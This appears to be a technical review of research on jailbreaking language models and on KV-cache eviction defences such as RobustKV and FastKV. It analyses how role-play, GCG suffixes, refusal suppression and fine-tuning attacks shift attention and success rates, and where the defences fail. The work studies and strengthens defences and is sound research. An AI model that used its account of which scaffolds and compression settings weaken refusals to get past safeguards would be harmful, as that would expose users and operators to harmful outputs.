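The claim that role-play raises attention comes from one clause in AnchorKV's related-work section. Ni and Lao write that RobustKV's assumption that harmful requests rank low is based on observation and "is not guaranteed" for jailbreaks that use role-play to "elevate the harmful query's attention". They cite no study for this and name no such jailbreak. They run only one attack, AdvPrompter, and don't report how much attention any request received.

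Elsewhere in the paper, Ni and Lao use the opposite pattern to explain why AdvPrompter works better on a compressed cache. They propose that the text around the request gets high attention scores, so the compressor deletes the request's own tokens. The two statements are compatible because they concern different jailbreaks, but the role-play clause describes a possible exception that Ni and Lao did not observe.

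A successful role-play can't draw all attention away from the harmful request, because the model has to use the request at some point to write a harmful answer that is on topic. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about Attention Sharpening, their defence that concentrates attention on fewer tokens. They argue that if attention concentrates on the scaffold, the model may not pick up the harmful intent, and the attack fails.

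Whether role-play raises attention to the harmful request depends on the baseline. Role-play might give the request more attention than it gets alone, or only more than it gets next to a GCG suffix. RobustKV depends on neither comparison, because it misses the request's tokens if they stay out of the bottom fifth of the ranking, even if their attention has fallen. Evidence that attention falls therefore counts against the wording of the clause more than against the objection to RobustKV.

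A limited search of preprints found no later measurement of attention rank in role-play jailbreaks. The available evidence comes from other types of jailbreak and from measurements of quantities related to rank.

### How much attention the request loses

The main evidence against the claim is *Attention Slipping*. Hu and colleagues measured attention at the moment when the model is about to write the first token of its answer. For each head *h* in each layer *l*, they added up the attention scores of the request's tokens:

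$$p^{h,l} = \sum_{i=n_1}^{n_2} \alpha_{n,i}^{(l,h)}$$

Here *n* is the last token of the input, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the positions of the request's first and last tokens. The attention rate divides the total inside the jailbreak, *p<sub>a</sub>*, by the total when the request stands alone, *p<sub>b</sub>*:

$$\mathrm{ar}^{h,l} = \frac{p_a^{h,l}}{p_b^{h,l}}$$

A rate of 1 means that the request kept its whole share, and a rate of 0.5 means that it lost half.

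Hu and colleagues ran GCG on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench against four open models: Gemma2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. GCG optimised a 60-token suffix over 2,000 steps. On Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate across all layers and heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. The rate also fell on the other three models.

Prompt length doesn't explain this drop, because the suffix had 60 tokens throughout. Adding a suffix seems to have reduced attention to the request by about a fifth, and optimising the suffix reduced it much more. This is strong evidence about GCG but weaker evidence about role-play scaffolds, which consist of ordinary language and which attackers often write by hand.

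AutoDAN and many-shot prompts don't offer such a clear path from a failed prompt to a successful one, so Hu and colleagues worked backwards from finished jailbreaks. They left the request unchanged and replaced randomly chosen parts of the scaffold with the letter "x", masking first all of it, then 50, 25 and 12.5 per cent, and finally none. If each "x" replaces one token, as the description suggests, the prompt stays the same length at every step, so a change in the attention rate reflects the scaffold's content rather than its length.

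As Hu and colleagues restored more of the original scaffold, the attack success rate rose and the attention rate fell. They report this for both kinds of attack on all four models, but only in plots, so there are no medians to compare with the GCG result. Their many-shot prompts had only eight invented exchanges each because longer ones exceeded the available memory.

A weakness of masking as a test is that it compares a working scaffold with meaningless filler, and any readable text might draw more attention than a row of placeholders. To isolate the jailbreak's effect, researchers would need to compare the scaffold with harmless passages of the same length.

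Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made this kind of comparison for suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They calculated how much each part of the prompt contributes to an attention layer's output at the last position before the answer. Their "dominance score" combines the attention scores with the content the model draws from each token. The dominance scores for all tokens add up to one.

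Using 30 harmful requests and Gemma2-2B, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds:

- random characters or words
- irrelevant text, such as a historical fact
- instructions about style
- forceful instructions to begin with something harmless
- forceful handwritten instructions to comply, which are a simple jailbreak

The GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the others and suppressed the request's contribution far more. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. Readable text alone therefore doesn't have the same effect as GCG.

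The result for handwritten instructions matters most for role-play because these instructions are also a jailbreak in plain language. They displaced the request much less than GCG's optimised gibberish did, so GCG's strong effect may be a poor guide to jailbreaks that people write by hand. None of the six kinds of suffix was a role-play, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave other types of attack to future work.

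They also tested whether GCG needs this attention by taking 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocking the final positions of the prompt, which mark the start of the model's turn, from attending to the suffix. Nearly all of the attacks then failed. Suffixes that worked on a wider range of requests also tended to dominate more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 across 350 suffixes. Drawing attention to the scaffold is therefore part of how GCG works.

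Ben-Tov and colleagues turned this finding into a defence that works in almost the opposite way to RobustKV. It weakens the strongest 1 per cent of attention links from the user's text to the final positions, leaving them at a tenth of their strength. On prompts chosen so that GCG succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, this lowered the ASR to 9 per cent on Gemma2-2B, 16 per cent on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. If a role-play pushed the request to the top of the ranking, this defence would weaken the request, while RobustKV would leave it in place.

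### Measurements closer to role-play

Some of the AutoDAN prompts in *Attention Slipping* probably involve fiction. The example printed in the paper asks the model to answer from a character's point of view and quotes the request almost word for word. If other prompts in the set resemble it, attention to the request falls in at least some role-play. But the results don't separate prompts with a character from prompts without one. The paper's example of PAIR, which uses a second model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, is a more obvious role-play, but Hu and colleagues used PAIR only to test defences and didn't measure its attention rate.

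An older study, *Feint and Attack* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2024), covers more attacks of this type. It measured the average attention on "sensitive" verbs and nouns while Llama-2 models wrote their answers, using 520 AdvBench requests and five attacks. Two of the attacks, PAIR and DeepInception, often rely on fiction. DeepInception nests one imagined scene inside another. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with success judged both by fixed rules and by GPT-4o.

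| Attack | Attention on sensitive words | ASR, fixed rules | ASR, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.0096 | 28% | 12% |
| TAP | 0.0089 | 30% | 23% |
| DeepInception | 0.0087 | 69% | 28% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.0070 | 71% | 43% |
| BaitAttack | 0.0053 | 72% | 65% |

Attacks that drew less attention to sensitive words succeeded more often. Pu and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak works by distracting the model from those words. The order of the attacks fits this conclusion, but the sizes of the differences fit it less well. DeepInception drew only 9 per cent less attention to sensitive words than PAIR, but its success rate was more than twice as high on both measures.

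Prompt length could produce the same order. The measure is an average that takes the number of tokens into account, and the average token in a longer prompt gets less attention because more tokens share the same total. If the model spread its attention evenly, each token would get 0.0096 in a prompt of about 104 tokens and 0.0053 in a prompt of about 189. Differences in prompt length could therefore explain the whole range in the table, even if no attack drew attention away from sensitive words in particular.

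The table also has no figure for the plain requests, so it can't show whether an attack raised or lowered attention compared with the request alone. In the individual examples that Pu and colleagues plot, attention concentrated on the sensitive words in a plain harmful request and in a failed attack, but moved to the harmless task around them in a successful attack. Their success rates also need some caution, because the figure for ReNeLLM on this model, as judged by GPT-4o, is 43 per cent in the table above but 64 and 84 per cent in later tables of the same paper.

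The most direct evidence about personas is a single example from Zhang and colleagues' study of persona prompts, which used a gradient-based measure of attention on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without the persona, the three highest-scoring tokens came from the harmful request, and the model refused. With the persona, the top three came from its instructions about tone, and the model answered. This counts against the idea that role-play raises attention to the harmful request, but one prompt can't support a general conclusion. The example also covers only the top of the ranking, and a request with no tokens in the top three can still rank far above the bottom fifth.

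Chowdhury and colleagues studied role-play more systematically than anyone else mentioned here, using prompts that contain the request verbatim. However, they mainly measured hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at a given layer, rather than attention rank. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then measured how far apart the model's hidden states were for the two, both at the tokens of the request and at the markers that open the model's answer.

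When role-play overturned a refusal, the difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but shrank at the start of the answer. It shrank more in successful attacks than in attacks the model still refused, where there were enough of both to compare. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back at the start of the answer, refusals returned. Prompts modelled on GUARD, an automated role-play attack, showed a similar pattern.

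The model therefore represents the request as harmful, but this information has less effect on the answer. A loss of attention could cause this, because attention is the only way information moves from one position to another. But the final positions might instead attend to the request as much as before and take different information from it, or the scaffold might add content that counteracts the representation of harm. Chowdhury and colleagues also swapped the outputs of individual attention heads between prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each output combines attention scores with values, so a swap that changes the answer doesn't show whether the scores changed.

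### A falling share and a high rank

Even if role-play always lowers the request's share of attention, the request can still remain after eviction. In this invented example, a 10-token request first stands alone and then appears among 90 tokens of role-play. The remaining attention goes to tokens outside the user's text, such as the markers between conversation turns.

| Part of the input | Share when the request stands alone | Share inside the role-play | Average per token inside the role-play |
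|---|---|---|---|
| Request (10 tokens) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Scaffold (90 tokens) | None | 0.40 | 0.0044 |
| Other tokens | 0.40 | 0.40 | Not needed here |

The attention rate is 0.20 divided by 0.60, or 0.33, so the request has lost two-thirds of its attention. This is a large drop by the standard of *Attention Slipping*, but the average request token still gets about four and a half times as much attention as the average scaffold token. If the tokens within each part have similar scores, all 20 tokens that RobustKV evicts from the user's text come from the scaffold.

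How far would the rate have to fall before the request ranked low? Suppose, as in the example, that the request and scaffold together get the same total that the request got alone. If the request has *m* tokens and the scaffold has *s*, the average request token scores below the average scaffold token only when

$$\mathrm{ar} < \frac{m}{m+s}$$

In the example, the threshold is 10 divided by 100, or 0.10, and it falls as the scaffold grows. For a 15-token request inside a 285-token story, it is 0.05, so the request could lose 90 per cent of its attention and still score above average. This helps long role-play prompts, because their many low-scoring words can fill the bottom of the ranking.

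By the same calculation, the published rate doesn't establish where the request ranked, even for GCG. With a 60-token suffix and an assumed request length of 15 tokens, the threshold is 0.20. The median rate on Gemma2-9B was about 0.3, so the average request token would still have about 1.7 times the score of the average suffix token. But the suffix may also take attention from tokens outside the user's text, as Ben-Tov and colleagues' results suggest. If that raised the combined total for request and suffix by half, the threshold would rise to 0.30, equal to the median.

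As in the earlier case of one dominant scaffold token, averages are only a rough guide to rank. An attention rate above 1 for a role-play prompt would mean that total attention to the request had grown, but a few of the request's words might account for all the growth while the rest ranked low.

### Differences between layers and heads

A single figure for a whole model can hide opposite results in different heads or layers. The median rate of 0.3 on Gemma2-9B means that half of the measured heads had a higher rate, and the request could survive eviction in some of those. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' data, a suffix's strength in the later middle layers was related to how widely it worked, but its strength in the first and last layers was not.

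Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found a similar division among the heads that help a model refuse. They measured how much each head contributes to the "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that is strong when the model is about to refuse. They compared plain requests that the model refused with successful jailbreaks of the same requests, made with GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot prompts and PAIR. About 10,000 attempts produced only 378 such pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

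Some heads in the early layers contributed strongly to refusal for plain requests but much less under attack. Other heads, in the middle layers, stayed active even when the attack succeeded. When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of the early heads, the model answered more than 95 per cent of the requests it had previously refused.

They traced the weakening of the heads to the scaffold's tokens, which contributed negatively to the refusal direction. This could happen without the request losing attention. As an invented example, suppose a head gives half its attention to the request and half to the scaffold. If the request pushes one unit towards refusal and the scaffold pushes one unit away from it, the two cancel out, although the request still has half the attention. A role-play that worked this way could keep the request high in the ranking and still prevent a refusal.

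Yin and colleagues measured contributions to refusal, not attention rank, so they don't show that this happens to requests ranked above the bottom fifth. Their results do show that attention scores alone can't explain why a jailbreak works, and that it's unsafe to assume the request in a successful jailbreak always ranks low.

### Timing and wording

The studies also measure attention at different times. Hu and colleagues measured it only at the first token of the answer, while Pu and colleagues averaged it over the whole answer. A model playing a character may begin by setting the scene and turn to the request a few sentences later. If so, measuring at the first token would underestimate how much the model uses the request. Averaging over the whole answer would include the later attention but mix it with attention during the scene-setting.

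Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so attention to harmful words can be measured in those steps as well as in the prompt. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* that successful jailbreak prompts drew less attention to harmful words in the prompt, and more to harmful words in the reasoning, than failed ones did.

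RobustKV ranks the tokens before the answer begins, so later attention can't affect what it deletes. High attention to the request, measured over the whole answer, could therefore be consistent with RobustKV's argument.

The choice of query may matter particularly in role-play. With Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts, a method that ranks tokens by attention from the end of the prompt would use queries from the instructions that follow the request. Those instructions could raise the request's rank if they refer back to it, or favour the persona if they mainly describe how the character should speak. Neither effect follows from role-play alone, so two prompts with the same character and request could give different rankings.

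Changes in wording can also distort the results. Several attacks in Pu and colleagues' table rewrite the request. If the new version replaces an alarming noun with a mild phrase, attention to alarming words falls because there are fewer of them, even if the model attends to the mild phrase just as closely. A low score on sensitive words may therefore reflect the change in vocabulary rather than reduced attention to the request.

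Results for verbatim requests may also not apply to stories that spread the harmful goal across the plot. Even if verbatim requests always ranked low in role-play, the parts of the plot that convey the goal could still rank high, because a model must follow the plot to continue the story.

### A measurement that would decide the question

A direct test could use existing methods. It would need an open model on which role-play works often enough to provide plenty of successful attacks, and it would have these steps:

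1. Choose harmful requests that the model refuses when they stand alone, and quote each one verbatim in a single block.
2. Place each request in a role-play scaffold, and separately in a harmless, non-fictional text of the same length, with the same number of tokens before and after the request.
3. Record the attention rank of every request token, at each layer and head, using the same queries and scoring rule as the defence.
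4. Count how many of the request's tokens fall in the lowest 20 per cent, with a separate count for the words that carry its meaning.
5. Generate answers with and without eviction, and judge them by their content and not by refusal phrases.

If belonging to the request had no effect on a token's rank, about 20 per cent of the request's tokens would be in the lowest fifth. The figure should be close to 100 per cent for successful role-play jailbreaks if RobustKV's argument is right. It should be low if Ni and Lao's objection is right, at least for the words that carry the meaning. A figure of 50 per cent would be well above chance, but the defence would still leave half of the request in the cache. The answers in the last step would be needed to tell whether that half was enough for the jailbreak to work.

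The non-fictional text tests whether role-play itself changes the request's rank. If 10 per cent of the request's tokens fall in the lowest fifth in both settings, most of the request escapes eviction, but the fiction isn't the reason. If the figure is 10 per cent in the role-play and 60 per cent in the non-fictional text, role-play does raise the request's rank. Comparing the role-play only with the bare request couldn't distinguish these cases, because adding any text changes the number of tokens ranked.

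Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts would suit this test. Comparing their eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions would show which component changes the rank, and their matched harmless requests would help explain a high rank. A model may attend closely to a request because it is harmful, or only because it is the question the prompt asks it to answer. If harmless requests rank equally high in the same scaffold, the second explanation is more likely, and RobustKV would have the same problem with any scaffold that keeps the model focused on the question.

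The ranking step would take little compute, because the model processes each prompt only once and doesn't write an answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated the strength of their suffixes in this way. Generating and judging the answers would take longer, but is needed to connect rank to the defence's success. Results for successful and failed attacks should also be reported separately. Role-play prompts that the model refuses anyway might well draw a lot of attention to the request, and including them would make the objection look stronger than it is.

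## How often does eviction by attention fail against role-play?

A limited search found no general failure rate for RobustKV against role-play. The closest published test, in an appendix to *MetaDefense*, ran RobustKV against one short role-play prompt on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023. The attack succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time on the ordinary model, and 31.7 per cent of the time after an attacker had trained the model further on data that included harmful examples. Eviction reduced the success rate of role-play more than that of any other prompt type in the test, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Ni and Lao's objection.

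### The test on Llama-2-7B-Chat

The test compares four ways of presenting a harmful request, all of which keep its original wording in one block:

- A direct request has no scaffold.
- Prefix injection adds an instruction about how the reply should begin.
- The role-play prompt puts 42 words before the request, setting up a game with an imaginary AI that has no restrictions.
- Refusal suppression puts a list of rules about the reply's wording before the request and repeats the list after it, using almost 100 words in all.

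A trained moderation model labelled each reply as harmful or harmless. With RobustKV running, the attack success rates were:

| Model | Direct request | Prefix injection | Role-play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.7% | 64.5% | 31.7% | 62.5% |

*MetaDefense* doesn't report how often the same role-play prompt worked on this model without RobustKV, so the 1.3 per cent figure doesn't show how many attacks RobustKV stopped. If the prompt worked 30 per cent of the time without it, RobustKV stopped at least 95 per cent of the successful attacks, but if the prompt worked only 1.3 per cent of the time, RobustKV may have stopped none. The figure for direct requests is probably low mostly because of the model's refusal training, since these requests have no scaffold to draw attention away from them. The role-play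 figure is only 0.6 percentage points higher, so the model may have refused most of those prompts without RobustKV too.

The ASR with a defence running is therefore not the defence's failure rate. ASR counts successes among all attempts, while a failure rate should count them only among attempts that would have worked without the defence:

$$F = \frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *N*<sub>without</sub> is the number of attacks that work without the defence, and *N*<sub>both</sub> is the number that work both with and without it. *N*<sub>both</sub> can't be calculated from published totals, but it can't be larger than the number of attacks that work with the defence. Dividing the ASR with the defence by the ASR without it therefore gives an upper limit on *F*. The true value is lower if eviction made the model answer some requests it refuses without the defence.

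### The fine-tuning attack

The results after fine-tuning apply to companies that let customers train a model further on their own data. The company controls the original safety training and runs the model, so it could install RobustKV, but the customer chooses the extra data. In the standard *MetaDefense* set-up, the customer supplies 1,000 examples, of which 100 are harmful and 900 come from an ordinary task. For the RobustKV test, that task was news classification. The harmful examples use the same type of prompt the attacker uses later, so the four figures after fine-tuning apparently come from four separately trained models.

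*MetaDefense* attributes the high success rates to the rise in attention on harmful tokens. Ni and Lao explain role-play similarly, except that they attribute the rise in attention to the fiction rather than to training.

However, the paper reports no attention measurements. Its only example is refusal suppression, where it states that RobustKV rarely evicts the tokens most important to the jailbreak. It gives no count of evicted tokens for any type of prompt. The fine-tuning was standard training on example replies and did not target attention, so any increase in attention would have been a side effect.

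A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model less likely to refuse. This happens in the paper's other experiments, which don't use RobustKV. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on similar data, the attack success rate of prefix injection rose from 15.0 to 54.0 per cent.

The harmful examples may not account for most of the problem. In another experiment, the researchers took the version of Llama-2-7B without chat training, gave it basic safety training and then fine-tuned it on entirely harmless data. Prefix injection still worked 70.3 per cent of the time, compared with 79.7 per cent when a tenth of the data was harmful.

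A loss of refusals could explain the result for direct requests without any change in attention. If RobustKV ranks only the user's text and evicts its usual 20 per cent, 80 per cent of a direct request stays in the cache however its tokens rank. A model that has largely stopped refusing could often answer what remains. The loss of refusals probably contributes to the other three figures too.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could compare the attention ranks of the request's tokens before and after fine-tuning, or run RobustKV on a model fine-tuned only on harmless data. If the ranks stayed the same, or if harmless data produced similar failures, the attention explanation would lose most of its support.

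### The baseline for the fine-tuned model

To judge how much RobustKV helped after fine-tuning, we need the ASR of the same fine-tuned model without RobustKV. *MetaDefense* doesn't identify this baseline, but another of its tables has two candidates. One is for Llama-2-7B-Chat with only Meta's safety training, and the other is for the same model given an extra round of supervised safety training before the attack.

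| Fine-tuned model | Direct request | Prefix injection | Role-play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety training | 67.0% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| Extra supervised safety training | 11.1% | 56.8% | 55.2% | 66.6% |
| With RobustKV | 57.7% | 64.5% | 31.7% | 62.5% |

The baseline is more likely to be the model with no extra safety training, though this is an inference from the numbers. If it were the other model, RobustKV would have increased the ASR of direct requests from 11.1 to 57.7 per cent, which is hard to believe for a method that deletes a fifth of the tokens. Either way, RobustKV helped against role-play, because 31.7 per cent is well below both 72.9 and 55.2 per cent.

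If the inference is right, this is also the fairest comparison between prompt types, because all four attacks started from similar success rates. RobustKV reduced the ASR of role-play by 41.2 percentage points, and that of the others by only 4.4 to 9.3 points.

### RobustKV combined with safety training

The researchers also added RobustKV to models that had been given RepNoise or Vaccine safety training before the fine-tuning attack. Both methods are meant to help a model's safety survive later training. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations, and Vaccine makes the model less sensitive to disturbances in them.

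Each entry in the next table gives the ASR without RobustKV, the ASR with it, and the relative reduction. The first row uses the inferred baseline.

| Safety training before the attack | Direct request | Prefix injection | Role-play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.0 → 57.7 (−14%) | 73.0 → 64.5 (−12%) | 72.9 → 31.7 (−57%) | 66.9 → 62.5 (−7%) |
| RepNoise | 3.4 → 2.6 (−24%) | 58.7 → 41.1 (−30%) | 25.7 → 5.9 (−77%) | 67.6 → 56.6 (−16%) |
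| Vaccine | 13.9 → 13.2 (−5%) | 61.8 → 59.9 (−3%) | 39.9 → 22.9 (−43%) | 60.1 → 56.6 (−6%) |

Success rates fell most for role-play prompts in every row, in both percentage points and relative terms. RobustKV reduced the success of role-play prompts by 43 to 77 per cent, compared with 3 to 30 per cent for the other prompt types.

These figures also put upper limits on RobustKV's failure rate. Of the role-play attacks that would have worked without RobustKV, at most 23 per cent still worked when it was combined with RepNoise, 57 per cent when it was combined with Vaccine and 43 per cent when it was used on its own. For refusal suppression, the limits are 84, 94 and 93 per cent.

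Chance is unlikely to explain the reductions for role-play. *MetaDefense* reports some success rates as low as 0.1 per cent, which would require a test set of at least 667 requests. With 667 requests, and treating the two results as independent samples, a difference between two rates near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 3.5-point reduction for refusal suppression with Vaccine could easily be noise. The smallest reduction for role-play is 17.0 points, nearly seven times its own standard error.

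With RobustKV running, the same role-play prompt succeeded 5.9, 22.9 or 31.7 per cent of the time, depending on the model's safety training. Anyone reporting a failure rate for RobustKV therefore has to specify the model as well as the attack.

### Why role-play might be easier to stop

One possible explanation, following RobustKV's own argument, is that the role-play text pushed more of the request into the bottom fifth than the other prompts did. This would contradict Ni and Lao's suggestion, at least for this prompt. But nobody recorded which tokens RobustKV deleted, and the lengths of the prompts complicate this explanation.

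The role-play text is probably about 50 tokens long. With a 15-token request after it, RobustKV would evict 13 of the 65 tokens, too few to remove the whole request even if it filled the bottom of the ranking. The refusal-suppression text is probably at least 100 tokens long, so RobustKV would evict at least 23 tokens, enough to remove the whole request. Yet eviction did much less against refusal suppression. (If RobustKV also ranks a system prompt, it evicts more tokens in both cases.)

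Losing part of the request might be enough to make the model's answer harmless, in which case the ranking may matter less than it seems. If RobustKV instead deleted each token independently with a probability of 20 per cent, a 15-token request would survive intact only 3.5 per cent of the time. *MetaDefense* doesn't include random deletion as a control, so we can't tell from its results how much of the reduction comes from choosing tokens by attention.

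RobustKV may also have worked by deleting words that set up the role-play. The role-play prompt describes its imaginary AI only once, so losing a few important words could leave little to make the model answer as that character. Refusal suppression lists its rules twice, so a rule that loses words in one list may survive in the other. This would explain why refusal suppression resisted eviction better even though RobustKV had more tokens to delete.

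If damaging the fiction turned a role-play prompt back into something like a direct request, its success rate should move towards the rate for direct requests. With RepNoise, the role-play rate fell to 5.9 per cent, close to the 3.4 per cent for direct requests without RobustKV. With Vaccine, it fell to 22.9 per cent, compared with 13.9 per cent for direct requests. The model with no extra safety training doesn't fit this pattern, because its role-play rate fell to 31.7 per cent while direct requests succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time. But that direct rate comes from a model fine-tuned on direct harmful requests. A model fine-tuned on the role-play version may have learned to comply mainly when the role-play text is present, and may still refuse the plain request.

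These explanations predict different results for other role-play prompts. If RobustKV works by deleting the request, a longer story should make that easier, because RobustKV would delete more tokens, as long as the request stays near the bottom of the ranking. If RobustKV works by breaking the fiction, a longer story that repeats its premise should be harder to stop. The existing test uses only one role-play prompt, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

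### How far the results apply

The main limitation is the small number of role-play prompts tested. Testing hundreds of harmful requests with one role-play prompt gives a precise success rate for that prompt, but little evidence of how the rate would change with another. The large differences between harmless roles in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* suggest that it could change a lot.

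The prompt also represents only one family of role-play, the imaginary AI, with the scaffold before a verbatim request. The results may not extend to the other families, especially those that reword the request or spread it through a plot.

The test also covers only one model and one ordinary fine-tuning task, and other results in *MetaDefense* suggest that the outcome could depend on both. On three other models, role-play succeeded between 21.4 and 47.9 per cent of the time despite RepNoise or Vaccine, averaged over three tasks. That is often enough to test RobustKV on these models, but the paper reports no such test. On Llama-2-7B with Vaccine, role-play's ASR was 43.3 per cent when the ordinary task was sentiment classification and 17.6 per cent when it was solving mathematics problems.

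The researchers were presenting a rival defence, so they may not have given RobustKV the most favourable settings. The paper doesn't state what share of tokens RobustKV evicted, so readers can't check whether another setting would have worked better. This is a reason for caution about the high success rates after fine-tuning. It matters less for the comparison between prompt types, because the researchers had no obvious reason to make RobustKV look better against role-play than against refusal suppression.

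The attacker also did not adapt to RobustKV. The fine-tuning attack weakens a model's safety in general, and the role-play prompt is a fixed template written without eviction in mind. An attacker who could observe which prompts survived eviction might do better, although the evasiveness dilemma suggests that some of those prompts would be more likely to trigger a refusal. The test did not measure how often such an attacker would succeed.

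Tests of other eviction methods can't fill these gaps, because two methods that both delete low-attention tokens can give very different protection. Ni and Lao call RobustKV effective against jailbreaks, but cite its developers' finding that SnapKV, at typical compression rates, barely changes the success of GCG and AutoDAN-style attacks. SnapKV's results against scenario-based prompts therefore don't show how often RobustKV fails. *HijackKV* (2026) examines existing defences against an attack on stored keys and values, which is a different threat from role-play.

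The most relevant figure for an operator depends on whether customers can fine-tune the model. If they can't, the operator's situation is closer to the conditions that produced the 1.3 per cent result, but it still can't tell how much of that protection came from RobustKV. A company that offers fine-tuning would need further safeguards, since even the best combination with RobustKV let 5.9 per cent of role-play attempts and more than half of refusal-suppression attempts succeed.

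## Can evicting tokens make a model less safe?

Ni and Lao found that more jailbreaks worked on a model with a compressed cache than on the same model with its full cache. Like RobustKV's developers, they assume that compression evicts the harmful request's tokens because they rank low, but they conclude that this makes the jailbreak more likely to work, not less. However, they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and later work has found that a compressed model can stop using those phrases and still refuse.

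### The FastKV experiment

Ni and Lao attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AdvPrompter, using ten random seeds, and compared the full cache with FastKV set to keep 25 per cent of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the prompts in the self-attack, and Mistral-NeMo-Instruct-2407 wrote them in the transfer attack.

| Attack | Mean ASR, full cache | Mean ASR, FastKV | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attack | 0.440 | 0.506 | 0.066 |
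| Transfer attack | 0.299 | 0.632 | 0.333 |

In the transfer attack, the results for the ten seeds barely overlap between the two conditions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But running more seeds doesn't correct for a faulty judge, which makes the same kind of error each time.

The increases are also net figures, because eviction can turn a refusal into a harmful answer but can also make a successful attack fail. In the transfer attack, 70.1 per cent of attempts failed with the full cache. If Ni and Lao used the same prompts in both conditions, FastKV turned at least 47 per cent of those failures into successes. The equivalent minimum for the self-attack is 12 per cent.

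Ni and Lao suggest that the transfer attack gained more because prompts that work across models tend to spread their harmful content over more positions and so are more exposed to eviction, but they don't measure this spread. Ma and colleagues' explanation for GCG is that compression disrupts prompts tuned to a full cache. This could also apply here, because prompts written by another model may have less of this tuning to lose.

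### Refusal-evidence dilution

Ni and Lao call their main explanation "refusal-evidence dilution". It has four steps:

1. The scaffold draws a lot of attention, so the harmful request's tokens rank low.
2. FastKV drops many of the request's tokens.
3. The later layers no longer have enough evidence of harm to trigger a refusal.
4. The model answers a prompt that it would have refused with its full cache.

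RobustKV's argument shares the first two steps, but its developers expect the loss of the request to prevent a harmful answer.

Ni and Lao don't report which tokens FastKV deleted or whether the model's internal refusal signal weakened, so dilution remains a hypothesis. Their remedy also fits it poorly, because it makes tokens associated with harm more likely to be evicted and yet lowers the measured ASR. If losing those tokens were the main cause of the problem, the remedy would probably make it worse.

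The hypothesis fits the amount of text that FastKV deletes. Suppose a 60-token input contains a 15-token request near the start, and FastKV always keeps the last 8 tokens. At 25 per cent retention it keeps 15 tokens, including only 7 of the first 52. It must therefore drop at least 8 of the request's 15 tokens, however high they rank. In short prompts, the later layers may often receive only part of the request.

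FastKV also removes less information than this token count suggests. In Ni and Lao's main experiments, it selects tokens at layer 15 of 32, by which point the surviving tokens already contain information from the request. The model may therefore still have some information about what the attacker wants after the request's own tokens are removed. RobustKV recomputes the cache, which should remove most of this information.

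This difference could make both accounts correct, each for its own method, if FastKV leaves the model enough information to answer the request and RobustKV does not. But dilution also requires that the remaining information be too little for the model to refuse.

### How much of the request remains

The next table compares the two accounts for a 15-token request that a model refuses when it has the full cache. It uses invented thresholds, in which the model needs 10 of the tokens to refuse and 5 to give a relevant answer.

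| Request tokens kept | Enough to refuse? | Enough to answer? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | Yes | Yes | Refusal |
| 5 to 9 | No | Yes | Harmful answer |
| 0 to 4 | No | No | Irrelevant or harmless answer |

Dilution happens in the middle row, and RobustKV's account holds in the bottom row. If the thresholds were reversed, so that the model needed 5 tokens to refuse and 10 to answer, there would be no dangerous range. As eviction increased, the model would go from refusing to giving useless answers.

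If a jailbreak already works with the full cache, the scaffold has already prevented the refusal, so removing more of the request can't produce an additional success and may make the answer useless. A test set of only working jailbreaks can therefore show that eviction makes the model safer, but not that it makes the model less safe. Ni and Lao's test could show either effect because most of their prompts failed with the full cache.

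Which words are missing matters as well as how many. If a question about evading import duty loses the word "evading", the model may explain how import duty works. That answer contains no refusal phrase, so a phrase-matching judge would count it as a successful attack.

The experiment on secrecy instructions by Chen, Geh and colleagues provides some evidence that a middle range of compression can be dangerous. The prompt also contained an instruction about how to reply, and they measured how much of that instruction the model revealed at different levels of compression.

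With little compression, the model revealed almost nothing. It revealed more as compression increased, because it lost the secrecy instruction while keeping much of the text it was supposed to protect. At very high compression it revealed less, because it had lost that text too.

This resembles the three rows in the table. But in the secrecy experiment, the reason to refuse and the content of the answer were in separate passages, so eviction could delete one faster than the other. In a jailbreak, the same few words often supply both, so the dangerous range may be narrower or may not exist.

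### Losing the safety instructions

A model can also lose its operator's safety instructions. In Chen, Geh and colleagues' experiment, most of the five eviction methods, like SnapKV, tended to delete more of the secrecy instruction when it came first. Reversing the order improved secrecy but made the model worse at following the other instruction.

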